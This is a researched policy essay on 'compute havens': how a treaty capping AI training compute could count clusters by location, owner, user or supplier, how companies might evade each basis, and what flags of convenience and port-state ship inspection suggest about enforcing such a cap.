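# Compute Havens: Placing AI Clusters Outside an Agreement That Caps Computing Power

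## Compute caps and the countries outside them

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that developers may use to train artificial intelligence. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI models, measured in chips, operations per second or total operations. No such cap is in force, but several groups of researchers have proposed that states write one into an international agreement, mainly to stop companies from building systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

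An agreement capping compute, if one came into force, would bind the states that joined (the parties) and leave the rest (the non-parties) free. A company that wanted to train a bigger model than the cap allowed would have a reason to train it in a non-party state, much as shipowners register vessels under foreign flags and depositors move money to low-tax islands. How far this would weaken a cap depends on how the agreement counts compute and whether anyone outside it can get the chips.

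### Why compute is the thing to limit

An AI developer needs algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are information, so people can copy them at almost no cost and inspectors have little to look for, but compute comes from physical objects. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on that difference. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. They argue that states have a practical way to check on one another because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and training frontier models (the most capable of the day) takes thousands of them.

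The chips also come from very few places, as Koopmanschap and Barten set out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. With so few factories to watch, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from fabrication to its data center, and that governments could in the worst case stop all production. They consider only technical feasibility and leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, which may well become obstacles before any technical limit does.

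Compute is an imperfect proxy for what the proposals are meant to prevent. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed cap permits stronger models each year. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research for this reason. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit. A lower limit is easier to escape because a smaller cluster can break it.

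### What a cap could measure

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, in the way that the length of a journey is its total miles, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the speed. Analysts usually express a quantity of AI chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A real training run achieves perhaps half of that, the share that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs. The size of a run then follows by multiplication:

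total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Over 90 days, a single H100 contributes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

A cap per training run limits the total FLOP used to train one model. A cap per facility limits how many chips, or how much processing speed, one site may hold. A cap per country would limit the total compute counted toward a state, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each signatory's battleship tonnage.

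Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in four, all from 2025: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The third column of the table shows the result of the multiplication above for each limit.

| Proposal | Training run forbidden above | H100s that reach this limit in 90 days | Training run needs a license or monitoring above | Processing speed forbidden above | Hardware needs a license or monitoring above |
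|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | about 260 | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | about 2,600 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | about 260,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | about 260,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The strictest and loosest limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Some models that anyone can already download were trained with more compute than their limit allows. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Under the draft, people could keep using these models, but nobody could train another with that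 much compute. Al Ramiah's limit would allow training runs of both sizes.

How hard it is for a company to leave depends heavily on the limit it wants to exceed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each. At that price, the 260 chips needed to exceed a 10^24 limit in three months would cost about $8 million. They would fit in three 12-meter containers, each of which can hold a hundred H100-equivalents. Exceeding a 10^27 limit in the same time would take about $8 billion of chips and roughly 260 megawatts of power. Almost any country could host the smaller cluster without noticing, but the larger one would need a willing government or very weak oversight.

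To cover small clusters, Scher and colleagues also ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, the draft's threshold for requiring approval, and about four years to reach 10^24. The speed limits in Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals also restrict cluster size, but at a larger scale, since 10^19 FLOP/s is the rated speed of about 10,000 H100s and 10^20 that of about 100,000.

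None of the four proposals sets a limit per country. The closest measure is a cap on chip production, which Al Ramiah's proposal and the draft by Scher and colleagues both include. National limits would require negotiators to agree on an attribution basis, the rule that assigns a given amount of compute to a state.

### Where the talks stand

Any cap would need the consent of the United States and China, which have begun to talk about AI safety in general terms. On September 24, 2026, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit, US President Donald Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). But the two governments agreed during the visit to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

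Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC News that he and Xi both thought guardrails were positive, at least at a minimal level. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported both remarks, citing Reuters, in *Trump* (2026). Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi planned to work together on "reasonable rules", according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026).

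US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most definite statement a day later. He told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no AI should carry out major military action on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the presidents will meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

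None of these announcements includes a limit on compute. On the same trip Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A shared rule about who orders a military strike would also require much less verification than a cap on training, which would put foreign inspectors inside data centers.

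Some of the pressure for an agreement comes from inside the industry. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a three-step plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first step is to place outside evaluators inside each AI company, the second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is global coordination, in which democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, and he wants Washington to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Scher and colleagues, who do want a halt, concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

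### Whom a treaty binds

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it unless that state consents. If a treaty between the United States and China capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP, a country that had not signed it could host a run ten times that size without breaching it.

There are ways to bind a state that has not joined the agreement, but all of them are demanding. The state can accept an obligation in writing. A treaty rule can also become customary law, which binds states generally, but that takes wide and consistent practice, and a state that objects from the start can usually stay exempt. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Five states hold vetoes there, so even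 a cap backed by both the United States and China could be blocked by Britain, France or Russia.

The parties to a compute cap can influence countries outside it indirectly, by regulating what their own companies do abroad and by withholding goods, as Scher and colleagues propose to do with chips. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to draw in nearly all other states, some through offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, others under threat of sanctions. Their forecast assumes a coalition far more alarmed about AI than either government is now.

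They also insist that a halt must reach every country. By their rough estimates, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the US paused, and the next developer might catch up in a couple of years if the US and China agreed to halt without global enforcement. Those estimates are for rivals who start from behind. A leading company that moved its project to a non-party state would bring its staff and methods and have much less catching up to do, so the couple of years looks optimistic if companies can relocate.

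### Why a cap gives companies a reason to move

Most regulation makes an activity more expensive. A company that must test its models or file safety reports can pay for the work and keep operating at home. It gains from moving only if the move costs less than compliance, and if the requirement applies to products sold in a territory, moving the data center does not remove it.

A compute cap can give a company a stronger reason to move abroad than ordinary safety rules do, because no payment makes the forbidden training run legal. By staying, the company loses the extra value the forbidden model would have over the largest model the cap allows. Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with ordinary safety rules costs a developer $50 million a year, that moving a training project abroad costs $1 billion, and that the forbidden model would earn $5 billion more than the largest permitted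 one. The developer would stay under the safety rules but would gain $4 billion by moving to escape the cap. That gain grows as other companies obey the cap, since whoever trains the one larger model has no competitor for it.

Training is fairly easy to relocate, too. A training run does not have to happen near the model's customers, and the finished model is a file that can be sent abroad in hours. But a developer also needs power, staff willing to move, and above all chips. A model barred from the developer's home market may also earn far less than $5 billion. Nobody has observed how companies weigh these factors under a real cap, so this reasoning rests only on their incentives.

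A company can avoid a cap on computing power in three ways. It can place its cluster in a country that has not joined the agreement. It can own the cluster through shell companies, which do little business of their own, so that the compute appears to belong to someone the cap does not bind. Or it can split a project between several sites or countries, so that each part stays under the limit.

A compute haven is a country where a company can use computing power beyond the reach of a cap, because the country either has not joined the agreement or does not enforce its rules. The term is an analogy with tax havens, and no compute haven can exist until a cap does. The closest evidence from AI comes from draft agreements and from national export controls, which restrict who may obtain chips but not how much anyone may train. The analogy is also loose because a bank can move a deposit by changing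 a ledger entry, whereas a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts day and night and consists of parts that a handful of companies make.

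## Four ways to count a cluster and how each can be defeated

A cap on each country's compute cannot work without an attribution basis. A cap on single training runs needs one as well, since some government must have the duty to stop a forbidden run. Negotiators could choose among four:

- Counting by location assigns a cluster to the state where its chips stand.
- Counting by owner assigns it to the home state of the company that owns it, usually the place where the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters.
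- Counting by user assigns it to the home state of whoever runs workloads on it, including customers who rent it.
- Counting by supplier leaves it under the control of the states that made the chips, wherever the chips go.

International law supports some of these counts better than others. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of data centers outside the United States, explains that a state may regulate conduct on its own territory (the territorial principle) and the conduct of its citizens and companies abroad (the nationality principle). Counting by location relies on territory, while counting by owner or by user relies on nationality. A supplier state has to rely mostly on conditions attached to chip sales, as the United States does with export controls. Richardson and colleagues also warn that a legal claim to a data center is different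 from control over it. To get the center's records or have it switched off, a government still needs a company that cooperates or some means of forcing it to.

### An invented cluster

In this invented example, states P, Q and M have joined an agreement that caps compute, and states H and S have not. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is in H. A shell company in S owns it, and the shell's parent has its headquarters in P. An AI laboratory in Q rents the whole cluster. The chips were made in M.

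The table shows how many H100-equivalents each state would report under each basis if all of them reported. H and S are not parties to the agreement, so they have no duty to report.

| Basis | P (parent) | Q (laboratory) | S (shell company) | H (site) | M (chipmaker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Owner | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
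| Supplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

If the agreement counts by location, the whole cluster is assigned to H and none of it counts toward any party's total. The other bases each assign it to a party. Counting by owner does so only because the rule treats the shell company's parent as the owner. If the treaty used the owner named on the ownership papers, the cluster would be assigned to S and no party would count it. Even when the rule uses the parent, P has to find out that one of its companies owns the shell.

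A cluster of this size matters under every limit that researchers have proposed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power, assumes that 40% of peak compute is usable in operation, slightly less than the half that Scher and colleagues assume. At 40%:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

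10^27 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) = 25,000,000 seconds, or about 290 days

The laboratory would exceed the strictest proposed limit on its first day and the loosest in under ten months. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $3.1 billion, and the site would draw roughly 100 megawatts. This is a modest cluster by industry standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using a total of 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later.

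### Changing one fact at a time

Each of the changes below starts again from the original cluster.

Suppose the owner moves the cluster from H to R, another party to the agreement. R then reports 100,000 H100-equivalents under counting by location, and all four bases include the compute. Placing the cluster in H had defeated only counting by location. That basis is still a natural choice for a treaty, because inspectors can visit a building and count what is in it, and researchers already compile figures this way. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a 2023 pilot study that mapped 187 cloud regions, each a group of connected data centers, to 39 economies. But inspectors need H's permission to enter a site there, and H has no obligation to give it.

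If the cluster stays in H but the parent company moves its headquarters from P to a non-party, P's report falls from 100,000 to zero, even though no chip moves and the laboratory keeps training. Counting by owner now misses the cluster, as counting by location already did. Q, the user's country, and M, the supplier's country, still report it. A company might find moving its headquarters much easier than moving a 100-megawatt site, although its executives or shareholders might object and the move could have tax consequences.

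Negotiators could make such a move harder by considering where the managers work or who holds the shares. US chip controls already take into account where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Any test of this kind needs a precise definition of ownership. Epoch AI attributes chips to owners "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", which is sensible for a public database, but companies would contest this approach if a national quota depended on it. Ownership would be especially hard to define for joint ventures and leased chips.

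A company's headquarters and its physical activity are often in different countries. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) recorded which positions in the AI supply chain each country holds through companies headquartered there and which it holds through activity on its soil. Switzerland held nine positions through its companies and one through its territory, while Vietnam held one through its companies and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither connection alone gives a government control.

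A reseller can defeat counting by user. Suppose a cloud company in a non-party rents the cluster from the shell company and lets the laboratory in Q use it. The shell company's records now name the reseller as the customer. If the parties rely on such records, they will assign the cluster to the reseller's home state, and it will fall outside the cap. Counting by owner or by supplier still works. Counting by user also works if Q instead requires its own laboratories to report all the compute they use, wherever it is and whoever bills them for it, and the laboratory reports truthfully.

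Governments may prefer to get the information from cloud providers, only a few of which are large. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that providers keep records and help enforce rules on AI developers, but they expect that without international coordination some providers and developers would move to countries with laxer rules. In the example, P could still impose record-keeping on the shell through its parent, but the records would be only as good as the shell's knowledge of its customers. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) lists several ways for a renter to hide, including using anonymous shell companies, masking an internet address with a private network, and spreading one training project over several clusters. Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor what customers run, though they have the technical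 means to do so.

The next case splits the single site into 20 sites of 5,000 chips, all still in H and with the same owner and laboratory. The total is unchanged, so P, Q and M each still report 100,000 on their own bases if they add the sites together. Thresholds that apply to one site at a time will miss the cluster. Each site has a rated speed of 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, half the level above which Miotti and colleagues would forbid a facility. One site working alone would need about 16 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. If the 20 could train as one without losing speed, which is a separate technical question, they would still need only 290 days. Splitting is much less effective against a strict cap, since a single site of 5,000 chips reaches 10^24 FLOP in six days.

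The same trick could defeat counting by location even in states that are party to the agreement. If those states asked for reports only from sites with more than 10,000 chips, nobody would report any of the 20 sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect violators to try something like this, because groups of about 5,000 chips could collectively carry out a large run. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers. They also conclude that following chips through the supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret buildings, which supports counting by supplier, at least as a source of information for the other bases.

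Finally, if the chips came from a non-party instead of M, counting by supplier would miss the cluster, but counting by owner or by user would still catch it. How easily a company could buy chips this way depends mostly on whether China joins the agreement. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. If China stayed out, a haven could therefore buy Chinese chips, but the supply would be small and many Chinese customers would come first. Almost no suppliers would remain if China joined along with the United States, Taiwan and South Korea.

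That could change over decades. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that denying countries compute gives them a reason to build an entirely separate supply chain, though doing so would be extremely hard. Counting by supplier would then become less effective the more forcefully members used it. It can also miss M's own chips if M loses track of them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

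### How often the bases disagree

The invented cluster is designed so that each way of counting it gives a different answer. Real data centers are often simpler, but many of those outside the United States and China have foreign owners.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three of the questions that a treaty would have to separate: where AI compute is located, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that sold the chips. The study examined nine cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which together held about 70% of the global market, and found 132 cloud regions with AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the study's count by location, and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives its count by provider. The figure of 57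 for other locations is calculated by subtraction.

| | AI cloud regions by location | AI cloud regions by home of provider |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (for providers, Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 57 | 0 |

The United States hosts a fifth of the regions, but US providers run two-thirds of all regions. At most 54 regions (26 + 22 + 6) can have a provider from the place where they are located, so at least 78 of the 132, or 59%, have a provider from somewhere else. Part of this mismatch comes from the choice of providers, which left out any Brazilian or Indian cloud company. ITPro quotes the researchers as cautioning that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets. The count also treats a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands.

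The survey by Richardson and colleagues includes local companies and accounts for project size by using investment as a rough substitute for compute. It covers 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth a total of $360 billion. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Chinese companies working outside China accounted for another 1% of the value, and companies working in their home countries, including Chinese companies in China, for about 15%. The researchers could not identify an operator for the remaining 36%.

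So the site and the operator belonged to different countries for at least 49% of the value, even if every unknown operator was local, and for about three-quarters of the value with a known operator. The paper puts the foreign share at 53%, which seems to include Chinese companies' data centers inside China. Among projects described as AI-related, the US share was higher, at 56%. The survey ended in the third quarter of 2024, many of the projects were only plans, and an operator may differ from the owner. It is still the best evidence that a treaty counting by location would produce very different national totals from one counting by company.

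Worldwide shares can conceal the difference between counting chips by location and counting them by owner. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These nearly equal percentages describe different sets of chips, since the five companies own data centers abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

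A cluster's owner and user can also be different companies, though often in the same country. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. All are American, so a national total would be nearly the same whether it counted by owner or by user. But Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal in which the Chinese company Tencent arranged to rent 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips from a Japanese cloud provider. Assuming the provider owns the chips, they count toward Japan by owner and toward China by user.

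Counting by supplier gives the most lopsided result. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed processors in every AI project that disclosed its processors, and *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the think tank CNAS, finds Nvidia processors in 45% of the infrastructure projects that countries have launched to become more independent in AI. The treaty would also have to define "made", because Nvidia, an American company, designs its chips but a Taiwanese company manufactures them. Either definition would assign most of the world's AI compute to a single state. Counting by supplier is therefore a poor basis for national quotas, though it is a good way to decide who must keep track of the chips.

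### Using two bases together

After each change to the invented cluster, at least two of the bases for counting it still worked. An agreement that used any two of owner, user and supplier would therefore still count the cluster after any one of those changes, and a company would have to combine two changes to avoid the cap. Counting by location adds nothing while the cluster is in H, but parties would want it for clusters on their own soil owned by companies from non-parties.

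A cap has to count a cluster that meets either the ownership test or the location test. If it required both, evaders could escape by failing one. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty with different standards of European ownership and location, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*. Requiring a provider to meet both standards makes sense when a government is choosing whom to trust with sensitive work.

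Counting a cluster under either the location or the ownership test leads to double counting. In the earlier version, where the cluster is in party R and its parent company is in party P, each party reports 100,000 H100-equivalents, so their combined total is 200,000 when only 100,000 exist. This does no harm to a limit on single training runs, because it gives two governments the duty to stop a forbidden run, but it is a serious flaw for national quotas. A cluster in R uses up the quotas of both R and P, while the same cluster in H uses up only P's, so the parties would make a compute haven more attractive than one another's territory.

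One remedy is to rank the bases. The parties could count a cluster by location if it stands in a party state, by owner if it does not, and by user if the owner is also out of reach. Richardson and colleagues avoid double counting in this way when they estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim authority over. They take a figure of 54% for the share located there, and apply the 48% operated by US companies only to the rest:

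0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76%

The estimate has the same weaknesses as the survey, especially its limited coverage of China, where US operators are probably rare. Ranking also shifts the burden between parties. P could reduce its total by encouraging its companies to build in R, and R might well refuse to host them without a larger quota.

Another remedy is to divide the compute. For a chart of national shares of training compute, Dror Poleg divides each model's compute equally among the countries associated with it, so that it is counted only once. This works for a chart, but in a treaty it would reward moving clusters abroad. If H and P each took half of the invented cluster, the parties' totals would omit 50,000 H100-equivalents. Ranking assigns all 100,000 to P, so it is the better rule for a cap, provided that P and R compare their registers and neither assumes the other has counted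 the cluster.

No ranking helps against a company that makes enough changes at once. The last row of the table combines three such changes with the original site in H.

| Route | Location | Owner | User | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster in H, with a shell company in S | Fails | Catches, if P traces the shell to its parent | Catches | Catches |
| Cluster moves to a party | Catches | Catches | Catches | Catches |
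| Parent moves its headquarters to a non-party | Fails | Fails | Catches | Catches |
| Reseller in a non-party rents out the cluster | Fails | Catches | Fails if only providers report; catches if laboratories report | Catches |
| 20 sites of 5,000 chips in H | Fails | Catches, if P adds up the sites | Catches, if Q adds up the sites | Catches, if M tracks the chips |
| Chips come from a non-party | Fails | Catches | Catches | Fails |
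| New headquarters, reseller and non-party chips together | Fails | Fails | Catches only if the laboratory reports honestly | Fails |

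## Ships under flags of convenience

Shipowners can choose the state that regulates them, as a company might try to do under a cap that counts computing power by owner. A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, whoever owns it and wherever it sails. A registry that accepts foreign-owned ships is called an open registry, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience.

*From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) traces the popularity of these flags to the years after the Second World War, when Panama, Liberia and Honduras offered lower taxes and lighter regulation. Trade unions objected that such distant registries could not control safety or working conditions on board.

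Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the three largest ship registers. The table compares them with the three largest shipowning countries at the start of 2026, using figures from UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Deadweight tons measure how much weight a ship can carry, and the shares are calculated from a world total of 2.5 billion.

| | Million deadweight tons | Share of world fleet |
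|---|---|---|
| Registered in Liberia | 447 | 18% |
| Registered in Panama | 350 | 14% |
| Registered in the Marshall Islands | 318 | 13% |
| Owned in Greece | 397 | 16% |
| Owned in China | 377 | 15% |
| Owned in Japan | 243 | 10% |

Only 562 of 5,124 Greek-owned ships flew the Greek flag in January 2025, according to the newspaper To Vima. If a treaty capped each country's fleet and counted ships by flag, Greece's total would leave out about nine in ten Greek-owned ships.

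### What a flag state has to do

No state owns the high seas, so international law puts each ship there under the authority of its flag state. Article 91 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) lets each state decide which ships may fly its flag, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Under Article 92, a ship may sail under only one flag, and the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions such as piracy.

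Article 94 lists the duties that come with this authority. The flag state must keep a register and have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterward. It must also ensure that officers and crew are competent, regulate labor conditions on board, and investigate serious accidents. Its rules must conform to generally accepted international standards. An owner who registers a ship in Liberia is therefore still bound by international safety rules, but Liberia is responsible for enforcing them. The registry collects fees from the owners it polices, and owners who find it too strict can move their ships to another registry.

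Other states can do little at sea about a flag state that neglects its duties. Under Article 94(6) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state with clear grounds to believe that a ship is not under proper control may report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate and, "if appropriate", take action.

### The link that nobody defined

The genuine link requirement might have given other states a stronger remedy. In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission proposed to make the link a condition for recognizing a ship's nationality, which implied that a state could refuse recognition if the link was missing. Diplomats kept the requirement in 1958 but dropped the words about recognition, and negotiators did not restore them in 1982.

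The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered what remained of the requirement for a genuine link between a ship and its flag state in its 1999 judgment on the tanker *Saiga*. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognize the ship's registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because that state had no jurisdiction over the ship's owner or operator. The tribunal held instead that the link requirement exists to help flag states carry out their duties and gives other states no grounds to challenge a registration. As Cavalcanti de Mello Filho points out, the opposite ruling could have had grave consequences for the shipping industry, since open registries hold more than 70% of the world's merchant tonnage.

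Governments had tried to define the link in a separate treaty, the UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships (1986). Developing countries hoped to attract more shipping to their own registers, so they wanted a ship's owner, managers and crew to come from the flag state. Developed countries, many of whose shipowners had by then moved ships to foreign flags, opposed such a requirement. The open-registry states opposed any limit on their freedom to register ships. The compromise let each flag state choose whether to require national ownership or a national crew, and both requirements were loosely worded. For example, a "satisfactory part" of the crew had to come from the flag state.

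The convention needs 40 parties with at least 25% of world tonnage to take effect. It had 15 in March 2020, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. UNCTAD counted the same 15 three years later. Liberia is one of them, but Panama, the Marshall Islands, Greece, China and Japan are not. States with large registers and states with large fleets both gained from the existing arrangement, so few important governments had a reason to ratify. Under a compute cap that counts by owner, any country that hosts headquarters for a fee would have a similar reason to resist a strict definition of ownership.

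A strict definition might not have improved enforcement much. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a small state can control a foreign-owned fleet through offices in major ports, private inspection companies and the threat of striking bad ships off the register. In this account, enforcement depends mainly on whether the flag state is willing to exercise control, which is hard to judge from its ties to the ships' owners.

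### Inspection in port

Control by the port worked better because it does not depend on the flag. A ship in port is on another state's territory, and that state can inspect it under its own authority. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, sets out the procedure in Articles 5 and 7, which the UN treaty portal InforMEA reproduces:

1. An officer boards the ship and checks that it carries a valid certificate of compliance.
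2. If the certificate is valid, the inspection stops there, unless the officer has clear grounds to believe that the ship or its equipment does not match it.
3. If the ship has no valid certificate, or its condition does not match, the port state must keep it from sailing until it can leave without an unreasonable threat to the marine environment. The port state may let it go to the nearest suitable repair yard.
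4. The port state informs the flag state's consul or maritime authority.
5. If the port state delayed the ship unduly, it owes compensation for the loss.

Article 5(4) extends this procedure to ships of non-parties, requiring parties to apply the treaty's requirements to them as far as necessary to give them "no more favourable treatment". The rule places duties only on the parties and operates only in their ports, so it does not need the non-party's consent. A non-party's ship has no MARPOL certificate, so the officer has to judge the ship's actual condition. Parties to the main conventions on ship safety, loading, crew training, hull paint and ballast water follow the same rule, according to RISK4SEA's copy of IMO's inspection procedures.

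Registering a ship in a country outside the treaty therefore gives its owner no advantage in the ports of member countries. The treaty can work without universal membership if its members control enough of the ports where owners want to do business.

Inspectors also need to share what they find, or a ship with known defects could arrive at its next port with no record of them. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), the maritime authorities of Canada and 26 European countries inspect to common standards and record the results in one database. Russia was a member until its suspension in 2022. According to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found deficiencies in 60%. They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18% of inspections. Members also banned 19 ships from their ports, a penalty mostly for repeated detentions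 or for failing to go to the agreed repair yard.

| Flag | Inspections in 2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 548 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 55 | 3.3% |
| Greece | 168 | 6 | 3.6% |
| All flags | 16,474 | 688 | 4.2% |
| Liberia | 2,221 | 105 | 4.7% |
| Panama | 1,891 | 103 | 5.4% |
| Comoros | 89 | 21 | 23.6% |
| Tanzania | 85 | 24 | 28.2% |
| Cameroon | 35 | 12 | 34.3% |

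Ships from the three giant open registries made up 35% of inspections and 38% of detentions, so their record is only slightly worse than average. Comoros, Tanzania and Cameroon do far worse. The Paris MoU publishes white, grey and black lists that separate consistently bad flags from unlucky ones. It treats a detention rate of 7% as tolerable and puts a flag on the black list if its detentions over three years exceed what chance would explain at that rate. For a flag with N inspections, the limit is:

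N × 0.07 + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Cameroon's ships had 44 detentions in 138 inspections from 2023 to 2025, above the limit of 15 for that number of inspections. A similar formula, with the margin subtracted, sets the limit for the white list. Panama's ships had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections, below the white-list limit of 369.

A place on the white list helps a flag's ships qualify as low-risk, which means fewer inspections. This gives owners a commercial reason to prefer a well-run registry and registries a reason to drop bad ships. It probably helps explain why the largest open registries now perform respectably. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, found at most one weakness on 19 criteria for each of the five largest, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). But the detention figures cannot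 show how much port inspection contributed to this performance. Inspectors also choose ships by risk, so the rates do not describe each flag's whole fleet. The overall detention rate is higher than before the pandemic, and the Paris MoU has found no single cause.

### Tankers that stay away

Port inspectors can check only ships that come to port. Since late 2022, when Western governments put a price cap on Russian crude, a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners has grown to carry sanctioned oil, mainly from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz of about 600 such tankers, or 17% of the world's tanker fleet. They typically avoid the ports of states that might inspect them and often transfer oil from ship to ship at sea. The Paris MoU acknowledges that its inspection system does not cover ships that pass along its members' coasts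 without calling at a port.

Some of these tankers have valid registrations from states that seem to welcome the business. Gabon let a company in the United Arab Emirates run its register, and by 2024 the shadow fleet had made it the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho adopts the term "flags of deceit" for states that knowingly shelter such ships, and argues that other states may refuse to recognize the flag states' exclusive authority over them. This goes further than the *Saiga* ruling allows on its face.

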